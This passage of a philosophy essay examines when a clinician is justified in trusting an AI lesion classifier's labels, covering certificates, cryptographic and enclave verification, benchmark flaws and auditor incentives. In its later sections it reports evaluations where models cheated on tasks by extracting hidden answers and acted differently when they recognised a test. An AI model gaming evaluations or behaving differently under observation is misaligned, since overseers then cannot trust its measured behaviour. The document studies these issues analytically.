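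The certificate should give error rates for classes that she can recognise *before* she knows whether the label is true. "The system misses 40% of melanomas thinner than a millimetre" may help the developers, but she can't use it to decide which "benign" labels to doubt, since she doesn't know which patients have a thin melanoma. She can see which camera took a photograph, how old the patient is and whether hair covers the lesion. She doesn't have to apply a rule based on such features perfectly. If she overlooked the camera's name on a tenth of the camera B photographs, about 97.7% of the labels she believed would still be right.

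Each rate needs an interval. The 95% interval for camera A's error rate runs from about 1.3% to 3.1%, and the upper end is slightly too high for a clinic that must be confident that at least 97% of labels are correct. The certificate should also separate missed cancers from false alarms. To measure a miss rate of around 30% to within three percentage points either way, testers need about 900 malignant lesions, and as many again for each additional camera. Certifiers therefore have to choose a few classes that probably make a large difference.

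Some failures are worth listing on a certificate even if no one has measured how often they occur. If developers have seen the system mislabel lesions next to a ruler, the clinician can set aside photographs that include one. A certificate also needs an expiry date and a list of events that end it sooner, such as retraining the network.

Few published reports were written to meet these needs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes tests of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts about hazards such as cyberattacks and self-harm. It names the model, the hazards and the hardware but gives no scores. Schnabl and colleagues give overall scores for three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Both groups were demonstrating ways to run a test, so they had no particular reason to write for users, but a user could not learn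 from either report which answers to reject.

### Certifiers and the construction model

Schmidt and Blatt think most users must rely on other people's testimony for their reasons to trust a system, and they argue that certifiers should provide that testimony. Laypeople find it hard to choose a trustworthy expert, and individual experts vary, so Schmidt and Blatt want institutions that assess systems in a standard way, follow acknowledged standards and remain under constant scrutiny from expert communities.

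To do this work, a certifier needs the *construction model*, which lists the crucial design choices, including the system's main elements, how these interact, the problems developers foresee in particular uses and how they have addressed them. Certifiers can also use other methods, such as studies resembling clinical trials.

The construction model helps a certifier decide what to test, though it doesn't by itself identify which labels a clinician should doubt. If it shows that the network shrinks every photograph, the certifier can test small lesions separately. If most of the training photographs came from camera A, the certifier can compare the network's performance on photographs from each camera. The certifier can then turn the results into rules that a clinician can follow without knowing anything about neural networks.

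Schmidt and Blatt's example of the radiation-mapping robot includes both purposes of certificates, though they do not separate the two. The public and the head of operations need assurance that officers can rely on the robot. The officer who operates it also needs training in the map's limits, and Schmidt and Blatt want certifiers to cover this training.

### Documentation under the EU AI Act

Schmidt and Blatt see a legal counterpart to the construction model in the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The documentation required by Article 53 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, is intended for two main audiences.

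Developers must keep documentation that authorities can request, including the results of their evaluations. Annex XI lists its minimum contents, among them the model's intended tasks, architecture, training data and the computing power used to train it. For models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the list also includes a detailed account of evaluation methods and results.

Developers must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum, including the model's tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats and training data. It does not require error rates by class of case.

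Neither document is written for the person who reads the output. A company that builds a medical chatbot might learn enough from the documentation to warn doctors about certain questions, but the doctors would depend on the company to do so. The lesion system is not a general-purpose model, so Article 53 would not cover it. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems are closer to what the clinician needs. As adopted, they require instructions for use that give the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that may affect it. Those instructions would naturally include a sentence such as "accuracy falls with camera B".

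### Fingerprinting the model

A certificate is of little use if the clinician is using a different system from the one the certifier tested. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical vendor who tunes a model carefully for safety, publishes its test results and then serves customers the untuned version because it performs better. A vendor might also switch to a smaller model to save money.

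The simplest protection is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single weight in the network changes the hash, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same hash. If the certificate includes the hash of the weights, anyone who has the file can compute its hash and compare the two with very little effort.

A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but not that the model achieved the published score. It also doesn't help a clinician who sends photographs to a company's server, because she never sees the file on the server, and the company could quote the certified hash while running another model. The weights are also only part of the system. Software that crops photographs, or a changed threshold between "benign" and "malignant", could alter the error rates without changing the hash of the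 weights.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A developer could solve the first two of these problems by publishing the weights, but many regard them as trade secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs offer a way around this. They allow someone to prove that a calculation on secret data was correct without revealing the data. South and colleagues use a kind called zkSNARKs, which are short and which anyone can check without further contact with the person who made them. Their method works as follows:

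1. The developer converts the network into a long list of arithmetic conditions that a correct calculation must satisfy.
2. The developer runs the model on each test case.
3. For each case, the developer produces a proof that a model with a particular hash gives this output for this input.
4. The developer publishes the proofs, or combines them into one proof of the overall score.
5. Later, a user who doubts an output can challenge the provider to prove that the model with the same hash produces it.

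The choice at step 4 affects whether the certificate can supply a filter. If the developer publishes all the proofs, readers can use the individual outputs to work out error rates for any class that the test data identify. South and colleagues give the example of checking whether a face-recognition system does worse for some groups. But competitors could use the same outputs to train a copy of the model. A combined proof avoids this by revealing only the score, so the clinician has proof of the overall 95% but no error rates for particular classes. A sensible compromise would be a combined proof of the error rate for each camera.

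The main obstacle is the time it takes to make the proofs. The figures below come from South and colleagues, except for the last row, which comes from Wang's *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025). Wang applied such proofs to parts of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights.

| What the proof covers | Time to make it | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| One output of an image classifier with about 20,000 weights | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
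| One output of an image generator with about 1 million weights | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds |
| One word or part of a word from a language model with 250,000 weights | 46 minutes | 2.7 seconds |
| One matrix multiplication in DeepSeek-V3 | 57 hours | 0.3 seconds |

At the speed in the top row, proving the results for 1,000 lesion photographs would take under an hour, but a real lesion system would probably be much larger. Wang used a single workstation, mostly its ordinary processor, and expects graphics processors to make proving several orders of magnitude faster. Wang also had to convert DeepSeek-V3 to whole-number arithmetic, approximating some rare values. The proofs concern this converted model, so a certificate based on them would have to give its error rates.

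Other systems are already faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, zkLLM, takes about 15 minutes to prove an output from a model with up to 13 billion weights. *NanoZK* (2026) describes a separate proof for each layer of a network, so several computers can make the proofs at once. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a model's released weights once, and auditors can reuse that commitment in later audits.

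South and colleagues suggest giving the user the output immediately and proving it later, either every time or only when someone challenges it. Proving only on challenge takes less computation, but both options weaken the guarantee. They acknowledge that a late proof shows only that the provider *has* a certified model that gives this output, not that it used that model at the time.

This weakness matters more when a system has only two possible outputs. Suppose the provider secretly uses a cheaper lesion model that agrees with the certified one on 95% of photographs. The provider could answer 95% of challenges honestly after the fact. A 95% chance of exposing the switch would require about 60 random challenges. The switch would be much harder to hide if the provider also had to prove the exact confidence score behind each label.

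### Cheaper checks

Anchuri and colleagues replace the full proof with a spot check. A network calculates in layers, each using the numbers from the one before. The provider commits to all these numbers, so it cannot change them later. The user then picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks the calculation at each step. This takes the provider milliseconds instead of minutes.

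The check detects a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the certified one. In the experiments, it always distinguished models that behaved very differently, and none of the attempted forgeries passed, but it has not been proved that every forgery would fail. The check may also miss a slightly retrained lesion model that makes about as many mistakes as before, but now on images from camera A. The clinician's filter would then fail without warning. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, the method also reveals some of the network's internal values.

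Spot checks can also reduce the work of verifying a claimed error rate. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) study how an auditor can use a model owner's results without trusting the owner. In a simple version, the auditor chooses a large random sample of cases and the owner reports the result for each. The auditor checks that the reports add up to the claimed rate and then re-examines a few of them.

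To see why re-examining a few cases is enough, suppose the auditor chooses 2,500 lesions and the owner's reports make the error rate on that sample look two percentage points lower than it is. The owner must then have misreported at least 50 cases. If the auditor re-examines 150 at random, the chance of missing every false report is about 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 5%. The owner does most of the evaluation, and several auditors can check the same claim with little effort. This would help a certifier who wants a separate error rate for each camera.

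Couteau and colleagues show that the number of cases to re-examine grows in proportion to 1/*g*, where *g* is the smallest difference the auditor needs to detect, but that the number to collect still grows with 1/*g*² when the cases must come from the real world. Their method also requires *g* to be more than twice the average disagreement between experts. If the owner's and auditor's pathologists disagree on 2% of lesions, the auditor cannot use the method to verify differences of four percentage points or less. Couteau and colleagues also assume that the auditor collects the cases after the owner has finished training the model, and that the owner doesn't change the model during the audit.

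### Audits in trusted hardware

Schnabl and colleagues instead use hardware to certify which software is running. Some processors can run a program in an *enclave*, an isolated area with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor, which uses it to sign a statement identifying the running software. Outsiders can check the signature.

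In this protocol, the developer sends an encrypted model to an enclave and the auditor sends encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's files. The enclave runs the test and produces a signed statement that links the hashes of the model, the test program and the test data to the result. Either party can publish this statement in a public log. When a user sends a question to an enclave, the enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. The user receives the answer with a second signed statement that links the answer to the model and the test result.

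This solves the problem of late proofs, because the statement shows which model produced the answer at the time. If the lesion system worked this way, each label could come with evidence that the error rates for cameras A and B were those of the model that produced the label.

In the prototype, 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave. That was about twice the $2.61 they cost on the same kind of processor without an enclave, and 48 times the $0.12 they cost on a graphics processor, the usual way of running such a model. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on graphics processors to cost about five times as much as ordinary use.

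Trask and colleagues used such a graphics processor in their tests of Gemini. They cite its maker, Nvidia, for an overhead of less than 5% and do not report measuring it themselves. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing costs. They also mention similar work in medical imaging, where others evaluated encrypted models in a Google enclave.

People who use an enclave still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues say that the manufacturer and the cloud provider would have to collude to break the guarantees. That is less reassuring in their own tests, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify the signatures. The outside evaluators also could not inspect all of Google's software, because part of it was proprietary. The evaluators knew this and accepted the arrangement.

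The tests of Gemini ended when the parties shut down the enclave, so they can show which model the evaluators tested, but not which model Google's customers use. To show that, Google would also have to run the public service in enclaves, as Schnabl and colleagues propose, or prove in some other way which model produced its outputs.

### What the proofs do not cover

A proof that a model scored 95% on certain photographs does not show that the photographs resemble those of the clinic's patients, or that the diagnoses used to score the model were correct. South and colleagues write that such an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) makes a similar point using the example of a bank that must prove its credit scores come from an approved model. Before issuing a certificate, the auditor must also check where the input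 data came from, whether the proof establishes what the regulator requires, and whether the bank is running the approved software.

The clinician's filter also depends on which camera took the image, a fact outside the model. If the clinic's software records the wrong camera, she may accept a label for a camera B image, even though the provider can prove that the certified model produced the label. Marking the camera's name on its handle would help her more here than a better proof.

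### Whose filter it is

The filter is the clinician's even though the certifier discovered the rule about camera B, because she applies it. People commonly learn ways of avoiding error from others. A doctor may learn from a drug's leaflet that it is dangerous with certain other drugs. She has not run the trials, but she decides not to prescribe the drug with them. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everyone depends on other people's expertise. Hardly anyone would have a filter if users had to discover their own.

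Whether the user can apply the certificate matters more. Schmidt and Blatt's point that reliability depends on the user as well as the machine holds for certificates too. The clinician can see which camera took a photograph, so the certificate gives the clinician a filter. It doesn't give one to a patient who receives only the word "benign" in a letter, because the patient can't tell which camera was used.

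Suppose the manufacturer builds the rule into the software, so that the screen shows "no result" for every camera B photograph. The clinician then believes every label she sees, and these are the same labels she would have believed if she had checked the camera herself.

This case is awkward for the filter thesis. If the built-in rule counts as her filter, she can meet the requirement without being able to reject any labels herself. The thesis is then hard to distinguish from a demand for a more reliable machine. If the rule doesn't count, she loses her justification when the manufacturer automates the check, even though she believes the same labels about the same patients. A process reliabilist has no reason to treat her own check and the automated one differently if they let through the same errors.

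They may not do so for long. A clinician who knows why camera B causes trouble, perhaps because its pictures are too dark, can also become suspicious of dark pictures from camera A. She might notice that the software has recorded the wrong camera. If the rule is hidden in the program, she has little chance of doing either. So it can be better for her to hold the filter herself, because her beliefs are then more likely to stay accurate when conditions change. The same concern for accuracy favours the built-in rule where it works better than a tired clinician at the end of a shift.

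Her justification for using the rule still depends on the certifier's testimony, as her trust in the overall score did. With the filter, she learns from that testimony when she should believe the system, rather than how often it is right.

A certificate showing that camera A labels are right 98% of the time provides the evidence that the reliability thesis requires for those labels. When she uses the same result to decide which of the system's labels to believe, it is also a filter fitted to the system. Defenders of both theses can therefore agree that she is justified in believing a camera A label. They disagree again if the clinic has only camera A and the certificate gives a single rate of 98%, with no way to pick out the remaining errors. According to the filter thesis, her belief would then not be justified, although the label, the photograph and the evidence that such labels are reliable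 could all be the same as before.

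## When a certificate fails, and why anyone should trust its issuer

A clinician who believes camera A's labels because a certificate puts their success rate at 98% needs that figure to be correct and to apply to the version of the camera she uses. Recent evaluations of AI models show several ways such figures go wrong.

### Errors in the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers have widely used to measure how well AI models write software. Each problem comes from an open-source project, and a program marks the model's solution by running tests that the model does not see. When OpenAI compiled the set in 2024, software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, three to each, to remove those with faulty tests or unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the reviewers missed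 a great many of these flawed problems.

For the new audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have, such as a function name that the description did not mention. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description, and the remaining seven had other faults. If no honest solution could pass any of the 82, a perfect programmer would score 83.6% on the whole set, only slightly more than the best model's 80.9%. The true number of faulty problems may be higher, because tests that wrongly pass bad solutions would mostly belong to problems that o3 solved, which the engineers did not examine.

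Some scores were also too high, because models had seen problems or their solutions in training. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and official solution when given only its identification code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning included information from the software's release notes about when that setting appeared.

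A test that marks right answers wrong makes a filter too strict. Suppose 20 of the lesion system's 32 errors on camera B photographs were mistakes in the recorded diagnoses. Then 88 of the 100 camera B labels were right, and the clinician sets aside all 100 to avoid 12 wrong ones. Test cases that leak into training are more dangerous, because they make a filter too lenient. Suppose the network trained on half of the 900 camera A photographs and labelled all of those correctly. Then its 18 errors all came from the other 450, and the clinician should expect 4% of new camera A labels to be wrong, twice the 2% implied by the certificate.

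OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI has since found serious faults in about 30% of that set's 731 public problems.

### Disputes over scoring

Sometimes the test is sound but the score depends on how the testers count certain results. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its estimates varied widely depending on how it treated the cheating.

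| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR, the outside evaluator, normally counts cheating as failure but did not consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that the model's abilities were probably not far beyond those of other leading models, partly because of test scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

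The right rule depends on what the reader wants to know. A manager deciding how much work to give the model should count cheating as failure, since she wants the task done as she set it. But even the rate calculated that way might not hold in her office, because METR thinks the rate of cheating also depends on how people word the instructions.

A lesion system could raise the same problem. Suppose its designers let it answer "uncertain", and in a test of 1,000 photographs it gives 900 right labels, 40 wrong ones and 60 "uncertain" answers. Its score is 90% if the testers count "uncertain" as an error, 95.7% if they leave those answers out, and 96% if they count them as successes. A clinician who sends every uncertain case to a dermatologist needs the 95.7% figure to know how far to trust the other answers. She can work it out if the certificate gives all three counts, but not if it gives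 only one percentage.

### Systems that recognise a test

A test is good evidence about ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way in both. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Every car had passed, and the measurements were accurate, but they did not show how much the cars polluted on the road.

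AI models can behave differently under test without anyone programming them to. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained models not to secretly withhold or distort information. In their tests, o3's rate of such covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the situation as a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this recognition and more common when they weakened it. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

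The problem has continued with newer models. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment. It found the model's misbehaviour fairly easy to see, and took this as a sign that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR says it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It does not think ordinary testing before release could settle the matter.

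Results from ordinary use, such as later biopsies of the clinic's own patients, help with this problem, but a larger test does not, because every case in it is still a test case. The problem matters less for the lesion system than for a chatbot that gives medical advice, because a simple image classifier is unlikely to behave differently in tests unless someone designs it to.

### An update that reverses the errors

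Suppose the certificate for the lesion system was correct, and then the manufacturer retrained the network. On the same mix of photographs, the new version makes 90 errors with camera A and five with camera B, but the clinician still believes only the labels for photographs from camera A.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Camera A labels right (of 900) | 882 | 810 |
| Camera B labels right (of 100) | 68 | 95 |
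| Share right if she believes every label | 95% | 90.5% |
| Share right if she believes only camera A | 98% | 90% |

Her filter used to multiply the odds that a label is right by 2.6. It now multiplies them by about 0.94, so she would do slightly better without it. The dermatologist who reviews the camera B patients finds five wrong labels among 100, when a random 100 patients would include nine or ten. The clinician expects one camera A label in 50 to be wrong, but one in ten is.

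Someone watching the system's overall accuracy would probably notice this update, but might miss one that made all of its 50 errors on camera A photographs. Overall accuracy would still be 95%, but only 94.4% of the labels she believed would be right.

To find out whether the certificate has expired, the clinic has to check the class of labels that the filter accepts. If the clinic compares 100 camera A labels with reliable diagnoses and raises the alarm at six or more errors, it has about a 94% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 10%. If the rate is still 2%, the chance of a false alarm is under 2%. A clinic could manage this, though it would have to repeat the check after every update it knew about, and occasionally in case there were others.

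If the manufacturer announces the update, the announcement is a defeater, and the clinician should stop relying on the certificate. If the manufacturer says nothing, she has no reason for doubt, but neither thesis supports her belief. Nobody has demonstrated the reliability of the version she is using, and it is no longer the same system for the purposes of her filter.

### Evidence about the certifier

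Even when a certificate is accurate and up to date, the clinician has only the certifier's word for it. Another body could vouch for the certifier, but then she would be relying on that body, and she could ask for evidence about it too.

Reductionists about testimony hold that she needs positive reasons to think the certifier reliable. Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use to choose between rival experts: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree with them, how other experts or institutions rate their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

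Laypeople often cannot judge an expert's arguments directly, but Goldman thought they could sometimes judge how well one expert answers another's objections. A clinician, for example, could notice whether a certifier has responded to a published criticism of its methods. OpenAI printed some of the faulty tests in its audit, so any programmer who doubts the findings can examine those cases.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman pointed out that it adds nothing if the other experts would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, as a guru's followers would. The formula for filters gives the same result. Suppose a certifier approves 95% of accurate claims about error rates and 20% of inaccurate ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a claim is accurate by 4.75. If an equally good, independent certifier also approves, the combined multiplier is about 22.6.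 If the second certifier just repeats the first one's verdict, the multiplier stays at 4.75. If the two use the same photographs and the same diagnoses, it falls somewhere in between.

Goldman put most hope in track records. A layperson cannot work out when the next eclipse will happen, but can see whether an astronomer's prediction comes true. A certificate is a kind of prediction. If a certifier has reported error rates for 20 medical systems, and biopsies or other follow-ups later gave similar rates, that is a good reason to believe its 21st report. The record may also count against an issuer. OpenAI's 2026 audit showed that its 2024 review had missed at least 82 faulty problems, but publishing the audit also gave outsiders some reason to believe the company would admit mistakes.

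The clinician would usually learn about these matters from other people's testimony, so most of Goldman's evidence would not satisfy a strict reductionist. Her own observations in the clinic would satisfy one, but if she has checked enough labels to confirm a certificate, she hardly needs it. A less strict reductionist can let her combine many independent reports, which seems to be how most people come to trust a hospital or an airline.

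### Who audits AI systems, and who pays

The certifier's interests are the easiest of Goldman's criteria to apply to AI, because new laws deal with them explicitly. Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of developers of the most powerful models. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the audits start in 2028.

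The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The developer pays, but neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, which chiefly requires it to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An auditor could confirm full compliance without learning how often the developer's chatbot gives wrong drug doses.

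The developer must publish the auditor's report but may remove trade secrets and other sensitive material. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company covered by the rule. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report.

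A California law enacted on 9 September 2026 regulates AI auditors but does not require audits (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). It requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may check whether the controls on an AI system meet the requirements of state law. They may not audit their own work or have interests that would impair their independence, though they may accept reasonable pay from the company they audit. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with that company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law bars them only while they are taking part in the audit.

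Some of California's rules would produce the evidence that Goldman's criteria require. Auditors must explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, and they must state in their reports what they could not examine. The state can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor from the register. But auditors must give their findings to the company, not to the public. The state must also declare on its website that registration is not an endorsement, so users would be wrong to treat a registration number as proof of competence.

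A companion law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI systems. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. According to DLA Piper, two members of Congress have released a draft federal bill on independent audits.

For now, much outside testing happens on terms the developer has agreed to. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR had evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, on the same terms. It says it understood the review to be a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions because of it. But it warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information,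 and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Some developers have proposed giving evaluators more freedom. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a plan by the AI developer Anthropic for independent evaluators to publish reviews of a developer's risk reports. The evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what they liked, including concerns about the developer's conduct.

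Evidence from another industry suggests that the terms of payment matter. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), ran an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The assigned auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it does not show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. The Illinois law rules out a fee that depends on the result, but it lets the developer choose a different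 auditor the next year.

### Default trust in an accountable institution

An anti-reductionist can say that the clinician does not need to investigate the certifier, because she may believe its report unless she has reason to doubt it.

This ends the regress quickly, but it can also justify belief in a worthless certificate from a company that sells them to anyone who pays, since the believer may have no reason for doubt. To exclude such cases, an anti-reductionist could limit default trust to accountable institutions, those that lose something if their reports are false.

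The limit can work in two ways. If the clinician has to know that the certifier is accountable, that knowledge is a positive reason for trusting it, and the view becomes a form of reductionism. If the certifier only has to *be* accountable, her default right remains, but it depends on facts she may never have heard of. On the second version, laws like those in Illinois and California could affect whether users are justified in believing certificates, by giving certifiers more reason not to issue false ones. A company that makes its auditor sign a strict confidentiality agreement could have the opposite effect.

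Defeaters are also fairly easy to find. METR's note about its agreement with OpenAI gives readers a reason to wonder what METR might have left out, though not to doubt what it published. A frank certifier can therefore seem less trustworthy than one that works under the same terms but doesn't disclose them.

### A chain of reliable processes

A process reliabilist does not require the clinician to justify her trust in the certifier. Goldman's 1979 theory distinguishes processes that start from other beliefs, such as reasoning, from those that do not, such as seeing. Reasoning only has to be *conditionally* reliable, which means that it mostly leads from true beliefs to true conclusions, but the beliefs it starts from must themselves be justified. The clinician reasons from the certificate to the label. Her belief in the certificate depends on the certifier's report, which depends on the testers'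 counts, which depend on pathologists looking at tissue under a microscope. The chain ends there because seeing does not start from other beliefs. She does not need to know that any step in the chain is reliable.

It does have to *be* reliable, though. Suppose one certificate in ten is badly wrong, and that with those systems only 68% of camera A labels are right instead of 98%. If users rely on each certificate equally often, the share of right labels among those they believe is

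0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95.

That is no better than believing every label from a system like the original one, so the certifier's mistakes cancel the filter's whole benefit. If the bad certificates were only slightly wrong, with a true rate of 90%, the share would be 97.2%. How often certifiers make large mistakes therefore matters more than how often they make any mistake. AI auditing is probably too new for anyone to have good figures for either rate.

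The reliabilist answer also does little to help someone who has two conflicting certificates. Even if only one comes from a reliable chain, she still has to decide which to believe, and for that she needs something like Goldman's criteria.

### The missing filter for certificates

The clinician filters the system's labels but not the certifier's reports. If a belief based on a label needs a filter fitted to the system, a belief based on a certificate seems to need one fitted to the certifier. She would then have to know which of the certifier's reports to reject. She would probably learn this from someone else's report, and she would need another filter for that. But if she may believe the certificate simply because the certifier has been right often enough, then demonstrated reliability can justify a belief by itself, and a defender of the filter thesis has to explain why it cannot do so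 for the label.

The system's opacity does not show that the clinician needs a filter for it but not for the certifier. On Humphreys's definition, the certifier's work is opaque to her too, since she does not know how the testers chose the photographs or settled disagreements. Other experts could go through the certifier's steps, while nobody can go through the network's in the same way, and this may be a good reason to trust certifiers more. But this difference concerns what other people can check, and it does not change what the clinician herself can reject.

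She could also filter certificates, ignoring any that don't name the version, have expired, or come from an issuer whose fee depended on the result. This seems sensible, and it would stop her using the old camera rule after an update she knew about. But the filter is reliable only if certificates with those faults are wrong more often, and someone would have to check that.

She could confirm the rule without taking the certifier's word for it by checking 100 camera A labels in her own clinic. She would still be relying on demonstrated reliability, but her own checks would now demonstrate the reliability of the rule and the system together.

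None of the three answers to the regress gives the filter thesis much support. Reductionists say she may use the filter because the certifier has demonstrated its reliability. Anti-reductionists do not require that demonstration, but if she may take the certifier's word that 98% of camera A labels are right, she may equally take its word that 95% of all labels are. Reliabilists treat the network, the certifier and her rule about cameras as parts of one process, and her belief is justified if enough of the beliefs that process produces are true. The filter can raise the share of true beliefs, but it justifies her belief in the same way as the rest of the process.

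A defender of filters could still require one only for the last step, from the label to the belief about the patient, because that is where a mistake does harm. That is a reason to require a filter for responsible use, but it doesn't show that the belief needs one to be justified.
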